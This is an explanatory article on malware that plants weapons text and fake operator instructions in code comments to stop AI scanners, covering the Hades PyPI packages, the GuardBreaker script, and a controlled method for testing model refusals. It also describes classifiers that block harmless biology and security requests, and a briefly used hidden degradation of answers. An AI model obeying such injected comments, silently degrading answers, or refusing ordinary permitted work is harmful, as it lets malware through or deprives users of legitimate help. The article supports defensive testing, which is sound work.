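# Testing whether a new AI model refuses to analyse malware that contains weapons text: public checks and systematic red-teaming

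## Why would anyone test whether a model refuses to read malware?

Malware is software that harms the people who run it, for example by stealing their passwords. Security companies look for it with automatic scanners, many of which now include a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. An LLM can read an unfamiliar program and describe what it would do. Developers also use training and filters to stop their LLMs from helping anyone build a nuclear or biological weapon. In June 2026, researchers found malware containing text about such weapons, which the attackers had apparently added to trigger these safeguards and stop an AI scanner before it reached the harmful code.

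Trigger text is text that someone places in a file to make an AI model refuse to analyse it. A refusal is any outcome in which the system declines or blocks the analysis, whichever part of the system is responsible. Nobody can tell from the file alone whether a trigger text will make a given model refuse, so someone has to try it. Within days of the discovery, a user of the social network X tried it with Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic had released that week, and the chat paused.

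### How language models read suspicious files

Triage is the first sorting of files into harmless, suspicious and malicious. It has to be quick because there are so many files. Developers install packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and an attacker who gains the right to publish there can add malicious versions faster than any person could open them. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that in one attack in May 2026, 84 malicious files appeared across 42 packages within six minutes.

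An LLM-based pipeline handles so many packages roughly as follows. A program unpacks each new package and copies the text of its files, or only the beginning of them, into a prompt, below a standing instruction to look for malicious behaviour. The model returns a verdict on the file, usually with reasons. Other software then lets the package through, blocks it or queues it for a human analyst, depending on the verdict. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes such a pipeline, which audits the small programs that customers run on the company's network. Individual developers do something similar, but simpler, when they paste a file into a chatbot and ask whether it is safe.

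Programmers leave comments in their code, which are notes for human readers marked off by special symbols. The computer skips comments when it runs the program, so they can contain anything without changing what the program does. An LLM reads the file instead of running it, and receives the comments and the code together as one long string of text. This helps with legitimate software, since comments often explain what a piece of code is for. But the scanner's own instruction also reaches the model as text. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, calls this an architectural weakness of current LLMs, which have no dependable boundary between the instructions they should follow and the material they should only examine. A pipeline could delete all comments first, but it would then lose evidence, because a passage about weapons at the top of a software package is itself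 a good reason for suspicion.

Indirect prompt injection is the hiding of text in material that a model has to process, in order to change what the model does. Cloudflare contrasts it with direct prompt injection, in which the user types the manipulative command into the chat. Many injections work only if the model follows them. An attacker might include an order to report the file as clean, which fails if the model ignores it. Trigger text doesn't depend on the model following an order, because it works when the model, or a filter around it, avoids weapons content as its developer intended.

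Zscaler distinguishes between a model that obeys, which returns a false clean verdict, and a model whose safeguards react to the weapons text, which returns no verdict. Software that counts "refused to analyse" as "nothing found" will let the package through in both cases. Zscaler therefore advises companies to escalate any file that a scanner refuses to analyse and never to clear it. An analyst then has to spend some time on the file.

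The practical reason for testing is that a security team needs to know how often its model refuses, and on what, before it decides how much of the sorting to leave to the model. *The story behind the intelligence*, from Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, gives similar advice about AI in security work generally, telling security leaders to start by auditing their refusal rates.

### The Hades packages

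The June case belongs to a long series of supply-chain attacks, in which attackers poison software that other developers install and trust. Researchers call the series Shai-Hulud and its later branches Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* explains that the name Hades comes from markers with Greek-mythology themes in the online repositories where the malware deposits what it steals. Zscaler links the earlier waves to a criminal group called TeamPCP. But that group published the worm's complete source code on 12 May 2026, so almost anyone could have made the June packages.

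Over the weekend of 6 and 7 June, the security company Socket found 37 poisoned files across 19 Python packages. It soon added 23 more package versions, including six genuine bioinformatics packages and several lookalikes with misspelt names. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes the payload, a JavaScript file that searches developers' machines and build servers for access tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys. The file opens with a large comment containing fake system instructions, written to look like orders from the AI system's operator, and text about biological and nuclear weapons of the kind that AI providers' policies forbid. The heavily scrambled malicious code follows the comment.

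Socket inferred the comment's purpose from its position and contents. Software that runs JavaScript ignores comments, so the attacker must have written it for some other reader, and a scanner that makes a quick check feeds its model the opening lines of a file. Socket listed refusal as one possible effect, along with confusion and a premature verdict, and expected these effects in "weak pipelines" that fail to mark the file as untrusted data.

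Another security company, StepSecurity, instead read the comment as an order to the model to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as verified and clean. Zscaler quotes this analysis and accordingly lists the Hades comment as an attempt to get a false clean verdict, with refusal as the other possible failure. The two companies may have examined different copies, since Zscaler lists two variants of the file, or each may have stressed a different part of one long comment. The difference matters to anyone who tests a model on "the Hades file", because weapons text is a much more plausible cause of refusal than an order to report a clean package.

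Neither kind of text does anything against older ways of finding malware. Socket names several that still work:

- YARA rules, which search for known patterns of words or bytes
- entropy checks, which flag stretches of data too random to be ordinary code
- parsing of the program's structure
- extraction of readable strings
- deobfuscation, the unscrambling of disguised code
- rules about what a program does

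Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, brought this passage to a wider readership on 18 June.

Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the six bioinformatics packages within 30 minutes of their publication. One clue, which did not depend on the files' contents, was that the attackers had uploaded the Python packages with Bun, a JavaScript tool that Python developers would not normally use. Socket's AI detection system identified the first wave, according to Plushcap's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, a summary of Socket's earlier report. So the comment did not stop every AI-based scanner from detecting the attack, although Socket's system may have reacted to the suspicious startup file that came with the payload rather than to the payload itself.

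### GuardBreaker

By the end of August the idea had also appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. On X, ESET described a script from the attack and attributed it to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually attacks the transport and energy sectors. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit with links to Russian military intelligence. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader, which is a program that fetches further malware. One of the script's comments contained a short request for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. On 1 September, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) connected it with the Hades packages of June.

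In a longer post of 10 September, ESET took the comment as a sign that the group expected its target's defences to include an AI system. That inference is reasonable, because the same attackers had recently checked for IDA and Wireshark, two tools that human analysts use, but it is not evidence that the comment worked. ESET names no product that GuardBreaker stopped, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) states that public reports identify no AI model or security product that the technique got past. RBC-Ukraine's *Російські хакери "ламають" ШІ-захист* (2026) nevertheless presented the intended effect as something that had already happened, with models instantly refusing and never reaching the body of the malware.

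ESET's advice resembles Zscaler's. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to know what happens when their AI tool refuses or fails to finish, not to leave the judgement to a single LLM, and to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells products with such layers, so it has an interest in saying this, but the advice is consistent with Socket's list of methods that trigger text does not affect.

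Some evidence also suggests that attackers copy such tricks from one another. Cisco Talos traced one piece of text, meant to suppress analysis by an AI-based scanner, to a named instructor of red teams, the people who attack systems with permission in order to test them. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that the technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack. Adding a comment takes an attacker almost no effort, so it can be worth doing even if it works only now and then. The absence of a named victim therefore does not settle whether defenders should test for it.

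### One user's check of Claude Fable 5

The security companies had described what the text might do but had not named any model that it stopped. The best-known result came from a member of the public. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reported on 12 June 2026 that an X user had asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to scan the Hades file and had received the message "Chat paused". Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as the general-use version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. The article does not name the user or give results for any other model. It calls the check "by no means scientific" and adds that models set up for malware scanning would probably perform better.

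Going beyond its evidence, Tom's Hardware then suggested that a chatbot might tell a developer that a package containing malware is safe. But a developer who sees "Chat paused" knows the chatbot hasn't given a verdict. The danger is greater in an automated pipeline, where perhaps nobody sees the message and the software may treat the missing verdict as a pass.

Later the same day, on the evening of 12 June, the Azerbaijani news agency Report dropped the caveat in its own version of the story, *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), which gave Tom's Hardware as its source. Report wrote that the weapons text had caused "some AI models" to stop, and that according to the researchers, Claude had halted "during testing" because of its safety filters. Socket's article contains no test of Claude. Report had thus presented a single result, reported by an anonymous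 user, as a security company's finding that more than one model was affected and that the cause was known. By contrast, mattsbiodefense (2026) repeated the malware story in *Five Things*, a newsletter of 14 June, but admitted to not being qualified to check it.

Anyone who wanted to repeat the check had little time. On 12 June, three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models went offline for the time being.

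Even at face value, the reported result leaves open most of what another tester would need to know:

- how many times the user ran the file, and whether every run ended in a pause
- what the user asked, since a request for a verdict and a request to explain the code in detail are different requests
- which interface and settings the user had, although the message suggests the ordinary chat product and not the programming interface that an automatic scanner would use
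- whether the user also tried the same malware without the comment, or harmless code with it
- which part of the system stopped the analysis: the model itself, or a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that screens requests and answers

The lack of comparison files is the most serious weakness. Protos' *Anthropic’s public Claude Fable release has crypto on edge*, published on the day of the release, cited reports that Fable 5 was less permissive about cybersecurity than the version that Anthropic had partially released in April. The malicious code alone might therefore have triggered a safeguard. Running the same file once without the comment containing the weapons text would have helped to show whether that text mattered.

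It is also unclear why the user saw a pause at all. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* describes safeguards that have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in place of Fable 5 on some topics. A user who triggered these safeguards might still get an analysis of the file, but not from the model under test.

The X user ran a public check, which is an informal test by a user, journalist or researcher. The tester posts the result online, usually after a few runs through the ordinary product. Systematic red-teaming is planned adversarial testing with a stated threat, a defined set of tests, scoring rules and a record.

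A public check is quicker to produce than a structured test, and this one appeared within days of both the malware and the model. On 1 December, the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis launched the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which applies common adversarial techniques. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. These aims conflict when malware contains trigger text, because the file includes alarming words but the person asking for an analysis only wants to know whether it is safe to install.

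## When a model refuses, what has actually stopped?

A suspicious file passes through several pieces of software before there is a verdict, and any of them can end the analysis. The file in the Hades attack, for example, had a long comment about weapons at the top and scrambled code below it. A developer might paste a file like that into a chat window, while a security team would more likely send it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. If the analysis stops, the developer sees a message on the screen, and the team's software gets back a short block of data that it has to handle.

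### The path of one file

The analysis can fail in the scanner, before any safeguard acts. A scanner that sends only the opening lines of each file may send just the comment, so the model never receives the code. The AI provider's servers can also reject a request for technical reasons, for example because the customer has sent too many. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, lists failed input checks as errors with the code 400, separately from refusals. A tester who records only that no answer came back will confuse such errors with refusals.

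A request that passes these checks goes to a safety classifier, which can block it before the model writes anything. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers in its apps cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. Trigger text in a file comment therefore counts as part of the request and can get the request blocked, even if the user typed only a short question about whether a package is safe.

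To the software that sent the file, a block at this stage doesn't look like a failure. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns the status code 200, which on the web means success, along with an empty answer and a field named "stop_reason" that contains the word "refusal". Another field gives the policy area:

- "cyber", for requests that could help with malware or attacks
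- "bio", for requests that could help cause biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for work on competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for anything else that the usage policy forbids

For malware with trigger text, this field is a useful clue to what caused a refusal, since "bio" would point to the comment and "cyber" to the code beneath it. But nuclear weapons have no category of their own, and the field can be empty, so it won't explain every refusal.

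If the classifier lets the file through, the model itself can still decline because of its training. The API returns a model refusal as ordinary text, with no special code, so a program has to examine the wording to detect one. In June, Anthropic told developers in a billing guide that both kinds of refusal put the word "refusal" in the same field. The newer page contradicts this, so anyone reading test logs from Fable 5's first weeks should allow for either possibility.

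Classifiers also check the answer as the model writes it. This is a problem for malware analysis, because a good explanation of an attack tool contains some of the details that a classifier looks for. When a classifier stops the answer partway, the API can return the text written so far, again with the refusal code. Anthropic tells developers to discard that text. A scanner that kept it might have only a fragment that describes the comment, ends before reaching the code and contains no warning.

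### Fallback and the paused chat

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic's apps usually run it again on a less capable Opus model, show a notice about the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with that model until the user switches back. Someone who pastes in a second file for comparison is no longer testing Fable 5, and may not notice.

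If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and they can then edit the message or send it to another model. This is the most likely reason the X user saw "Chat paused", and it would mean that a safety classifier had stopped the analysis. However, the help page describes the app as it worked some months later.

The API has the opposite default, and a refusal stays a refusal unless the developer has asked for a fallback. The developer can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one to suit the category of the refusal. The response names the model that answered and lists each attempt. It is still possible to lose track:

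- After a fallback, Anthropic's servers usually send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that shows a handover.
- When an answer arrives piece by piece and a classifier interrupts it, the substitute continues from the first model's text, so one report can have two authors.
- The substitute may refuse too, or be too busy to answer, and the developer then gets a refusal after all.

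Testing tools add their own labels. Inspect, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tool for running AI tests, records "content_filter" where Anthropic's API returns "refusal". Anyone comparing the two sets of logs needs to know that both labels mean the same outcome.

Whether a fallback counts as a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. A team measuring how often Fable 5 refuses should count it, because Fable 5 did refuse the file. But the file still gets a verdict, and that may be all a team with a queue of packages cares about, as long as the team knows that the verdict came from a less capable model.

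### Fable 5's classifiers and the safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards. In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers would redirect requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The cybersecurity classifiers cover the various stages of an attack as well as exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they concerned weapons.

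Another safeguard, which covered some work on developing advanced LLMs, caused an outcry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found it on page 13 of the system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a model. Anthropic planned to make its answers to such requests slightly worse without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as within Anthropic's rights, if frustrating, and called the hidden one the damaging part. Late on the day after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The safeguard did not concern malware, but hidden degradation is worse for testers than any refusal, because the answer looks complete and nothing in it shows that the model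 could have done better.

Classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, and Anthropic prefers the second error. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains this preference as a safety margin. Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as a search for security flaws, in between. Anthropic sets the blocking threshold within the harmless part of this range, so the classifier blocks many requests that are probably fine as well as the ambiguous and harmful ones.

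The margin makes the safeguards less likely to miss a harmful request. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A weak jailbreak gets a user only slightly past the boundary, where the answers were probably harmless anyway. But the margin also causes more false positives, which are harmless or legitimate requests that the safeguards block. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

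Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When Understanding AI's writer asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system switched to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer.

Anthropic also reported at launch that the safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all use of the model, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens or hacking. A malware file with text about biological weapons falls into two of the blocked areas. The safeguards might block it even without that text, since Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the company's generally available models.

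In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The change helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and other subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses still trigger a fallback, now to Claude Opus 5, and a passage about biological weapons presumably does too.

### What refusals do to a test score

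The classifiers also hindered organisations that measure AI models' capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected their experiences while Fable 5 was offline in June. Each evaluator had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get, including answers from Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 as a customer would experience it, including the answers Opus 4.8 gave when Fable 5 fell back to it. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The resulting score was 64.9, the highest of any model and 3.5% above Opus 4.8's own score. With so few fallbacks, including the substitute's answers can't have changed the score much.

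Fable 5 refused a much larger share of tasks, about 35%, on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable results. The safeguards sometimes brought in Opus 4.8 partway through a task. Claude Code, the Anthropic programming tool in which these tests ran, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted, but these were different tasks, and the diverted ones may have been harder.

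The effect was largest on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and published two scores. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when those answers were included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure.

The gap of 37.6 percentage points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. So Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions and answered at most 62.4%. Since it got 55.56% of the whole set right, its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 55.56 divided by 62.4, or about 89%. A reader who saw only the lower score would think the model was poor at science, but most of the marks it lost were on questions it was not allowed to answer.

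Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks come from the blocked subjects. But in biology and cybersecurity, the company reported refusals on nearly 100% of questions. So a refusal rate measured on ordinary office or programming work is a poor guide to how a model will respond to malware.

Anyone who measures how much malware a model detects faces the same choice. With fallback on, the detection rate describes the whole service, so reporting it as Fable 5's result gives Fable 5 some credit or blame that belongs to Opus 4.8. If the tester turns fallback off and counts refusals as misses, a low rate could come from poor analysis or frequent refusals, which call for different remedies. It is better to publish the number of refusals alongside the model's accuracy on the files it did analyse.

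### How the newest models are set up

Anthropic has kept the general design but changed the details with each model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another pair that shares one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) identifies the substitute models for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* identifies those for the Opus models.

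| Model | Substitute for blocked cybersecurity requests | Substitute for blocked biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 since August | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | None; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

The safeguards on Fable 5.2 interrupt users less often than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's early tests put the overall drop at about 55%, with a larger fall for cybersecurity (about 60%) than for biology (about 40%). Anthropic says people can still use Opus 5.5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but that searching for them in binaries, programs already translated for the machine, may cause a fallback.

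Security professionals who pass the checks of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can use models with fewer cybersecurity blocks, and biologists have a separate programme. The biology classifier may still block an analyst with cybersecurity clearance, because the trigger text adds a subject that the clearance doesn't cover. The clearance also applies to an organisation's own code and systems. As of October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, and it gave a scanner as an example. So Claude might analyse malware without trouble in a company's own laboratory but refuse more often in the scanner the company sells.

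OpenAI uses similar layers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published before GPT-6 Astra was released, lists trained refusals, safety classifiers and a later review for misuse. The model itself applies stricter limits to accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so two people with the same file may get different answers. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has stronger protection against copying, again through training, classifiers and API controls, and this protection now more closely resembles the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

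OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automatic check may delay a response, which then either continues or doesn't appear. An earlier version of the page gives one message as "This content can’t be shown". GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model. If this monitor intervenes during a long task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the API stops. A pause during malware analysis might therefore be unrelated to the file's contents.

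OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an API error with the code "cyber_policy", whereas Anthropic's API reports a successful request. For most customers, OpenAI acts on the pattern of requests over time. If too many look suspicious, it can temporarily withdraw access to the model. The whole organisation can lose access if the customer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier. OpenAI can also block single requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain. A scanner that sends thousands of malware samples might therefore lose access because of their number, and the tester might think the next file caused the refusal.

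OpenAI has also used fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* told users of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier programming model, that the company might send requests that looked like cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one program showed a message when this happened, so people using other versions could have judged GPT-5.3-Codex by GPT-5.2's answers.

### How the scanner counts a refusal

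The same refusals can cause different damage depending on what the scanner does next. Suppose a company's scanner receives 1,000 packages, ten of which contain malware and trigger text. The model refuses six of the ten and correctly identifies the other four. It also refuses 20 harmless packages. If the software counts a refusal as "clean", six malicious packages reach the company's developers. If it counts a refusal as "malicious", no malicious packages reach them, but the company loses the use of 20 harmless packages that it may need. If it counts a refusal as "no verdict", all 26 refused packages go on to further checks.

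Zscaler's rule that a refusal should never clear a file is easy to break by accident. A program might pass any file unless the model's answer contains a word such as "malicious", in which case an empty answer would clear the file. Monitoring software that looks for errors won't catch a refusal from Anthropic's API, which reports it as a success. In the company's batch service, which processes many requests together, a refused item also has the result "succeeded". OpenAI's error code is easier to notice, but a programmer may have set the scanner to skip any file that causes an error, to keep the queue moving.

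Resending the file to the same model is seldom worthwhile, since Anthropic warns that this usually brings another refusal. Further checks can start with the older methods that Socket listed and could then use a different LLM, leaving only the files that remain unclear for a human analyst. Fallback can automate part of this, but the scanner should record which model gave the verdict.

A refusal alone does not prove an attack. The Hades attackers poisoned several genuine bioinformatics packages, whose legitimate code deals with biological data. In June, when Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, the clean versions of those packages might have caused refusals too. If so, a company that writes software for biologists and quarantined every package the model refused to analyse would have quarantined much of its own code.

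Anthropic recommends that developers count refusals separately from errors, count the answers that a fallback model supplied, and set an alarm on the difference between refusals and fallback answers. For a malware scanner, that difference is the number of requests that no model analysed.

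## How do you check one model on one file properly?

As far as anyone knows, the X user who gave the Hades file to Claude Fable 5 made a single request and posted what happened. Finding out what caused a refusal takes about 100 requests, and most of them should use files other than the captured malware. The steps are:

1. State the claim to be tested.
2. Choose the model version and the interface.
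3. Make a safe copy of the malware.
4. Write the prompt, and then leave it alone.
5. Run the controls, which are comparison runs that each differ in one respect.
6. Repeat every kind of run, each time in a new conversation.
7. Classify each outcome.
8. Keep the raw output.

### The claim, the model and the interface

"Fable 5 refuses to read malware" is too vague to test. A better version is: "When a scanner sends this file to Fable 5 through the API and asks for a verdict, most requests end in a refusal, and the weapons text is the reason." A tester can measure the refusal rate with the malware alone, but needs other files for comparison to test whether the weapons text is the cause.

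Some model names point to whichever version the developer currently offers, so it is best to request a snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) where one exists, and to record the model name returned with each answer. It is also best to record the date and time of each run, because a developer can retune a safety classifier without changing the model behind it, as the anonymous report *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns.

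The test should use the same interface that the claim is about. Chat apps can add saved memories to a request, and programming tools add long instructions. The API adds much less, so its results are easier to interpret, and it is what most scanners use. But an API result doesn't show what a developer would see after pasting the same file into a chat window.

### A safe copy of the malware

Defanging means altering malware so that it can't do harm if somebody opens it by mistake. The tester replaces the addresses of the attackers' servers with dead ones and saves the program as plain text, so that double-clicking the file opens it in an editor. Nobody needs to run the file, because the model only has to read it.

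Programming assistants can run commands as well as read files, so a model that tries to unscramble the code by executing part of it would be running malware on the tester's computer. It is safest to switch off command-running tools. If the claim being tested is about an assistant that has them, the test should run on a disposable machine with no passwords or keys on it, because the Hades payload searches for them.

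Defanging also changes the file slightly, so every malware run should use the same defanged code. A human analyst should confirm that this code is still recognisable as malware, because if it isn't, a verdict of "clean" might be correct.

### The prompt

The wording of a request can change the refusal rate as much as the file does. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent biology questions to 19 models, then repeated some of them on five models with different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's question). Refusal rates changed by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points for the three models from companies other than Anthropic, and by at most 6.7 points for the two Claude models. Wording can still affect Claude's refusals, though. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) got refusals from Claude Opus 4.6 on harmless code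 by giving the request a security theme.

A tester who adjusts the prompt after seeing results can unintentionally settle on the wording that gives the most striking answer. Weidener and colleagues fixed their questions before running them on any model and used one short system prompt throughout. They rejected a version of the prompt that mentioned biosafety because the word itself might have influenced the models.

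For a malware check, the prompt should be the scanner's own, or as close to it as possible. It should ask for a verdict and a description of what the code does, so that someone can later check the answer. It can ask for a short explanation with supporting evidence, but it should avoid telling the model to write out its reasoning in a separate field, as many automated prompts do. Anthropic warns that this request can itself cause a refusal, in the category "reasoning_extraction", so a scanner that includes it might get refusals on any file.

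### The two-by-two comparison

The file in the Hades attack contained both malicious code and trigger text, either of which might stop a model from analysing it. To separate their effects, the tester needs four files: malicious code with and without the trigger text, and harmless code with and without it.

The files should be alike in every other way. The harmless program should be in the same language as the malware, about as long and similarly scrambled, and unrelated to biology or security. The versions without trigger text should have a neutral passage of the same length in its place. If the tester deleted a long comment instead, a scanner that reads only the opening lines would read only the comment in one version and code in the other. Weidener and colleagues likewise checked that their harmless and risky questions did not differ in length.

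The Hades comment also contained fake system instructions. To test a claim about the weapons text, the tester should keep those instructions in all four files. Removing both together would make it impossible to tell which one had affected the model's response.

Suppose a tester runs each file 20 times and counts the refusals. These numbers are invented:

| | With trigger text | Without trigger text |
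|---|---|---|
| Malware | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Harmless code | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Adding the trigger text raises the refusal rate from 10% to 90% for the malware and from 0% to 85% for the harmless code. Replacing the harmless code with malware raises the rate by only 5 percentage points when the text is present and 10 points when it is absent. So the text causes nearly all the refusals, with or without malware in the file. The malicious code may cause an occasional refusal by itself, but with 20 runs per file the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

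The X user had only the top left cell. Even 18 refusals out of 20 in that cell would have been compatible with very different explanations, as these further invented results show:

| Malware with text | Malware without | Harmless code with text | Harmless code without | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 | The malicious code causes the refusals |
| 18 | 17 | 18 | 0 | Either the code or the text is enough |
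| 18 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Only the combination causes refusals |
| 18 | 18 | 17 | 18 | Something common to all the runs causes them |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The text does not stop this model under these conditions |

The second row shows why the test needs harmless code. The trigger text is enough to make the model refuse, but so is the malicious code, so adding the text to malware causes almost no further refusals. A tester who compared only the two malware files would find 18 refusals against 17 and wrongly conclude that the text has no effect.

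The patterns also call for different responses. If the weapons text causes the refusals, an attacker can stop the scanner on any file by adding that text in a comment. If the code causes them, the model is a poor choice for malware analysis even when attackers add no such text, and the security team needs either a different model or an arrangement such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The pattern in the third row might come from a classifier that adds up the warning signs in a request, where neither the text nor the code is enough to trigger a refusal alone. The last row is reassuring only if the analyses are also correct, since a model that never refuses can still label malware as clean.

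### The blank control

In the fourth row, the model refuses everything, and the tester can't tell why from the four files alone. The tester needs a blank control, which is a run with the same model, interface, settings and prompt but an empty file. If the model also refuses in the blank runs, the tester can't draw a conclusion about any file until they find the cause.

This happened to Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. He reported a fault in the programming tool Claude Code. According to *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), Fable 5's safety classifier fired at the start of practically every session on his account, and Opus 4.8 took over. In one session he had typed only "hello!", and the model had read no files and used no tools.

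Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a software company's account of the same report, adds that the classifier fired on a bare greeting in six consecutive sessions. Famulare concluded that it was reacting to the text Claude Code sends with every request: its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the names of connected data servers. One of those names referred to a dataset on the global burden of disease, so the biology classifier may have reacted to epidemiological vocabulary before Famulare typed anything. Disconnecting the servers and typing the same greeting would have tested this explanation.

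Famulare's greeting was blocked even though it contained no weapons text, so that text could not have been the cause. If Famulare had pasted in the Hades file instead, it would have been blocked too, and almost anyone would have blamed the weapons text. When a blank control is blocked, it makes sense to strip the request down in the same way, removing first the analyst's prompt and then the connected tools, until the refusals stop.

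The anonymous false-positive test shows that a member of the public can include controls with little effort. The tester put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, each in a separate session with the same fixed prompt, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so a fault in the questions or the testing program could not explain the blocks. Fable 5 also answered all 45 baseline questions, which covered mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The blocks fell on biology, chemistry and medicine, including all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 in virology. None of the 15 questions on computer security caused a block, but they tested general knowledge, and a classifier could treat actual malicious code quite differently.

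### A test with weapons text and no malware

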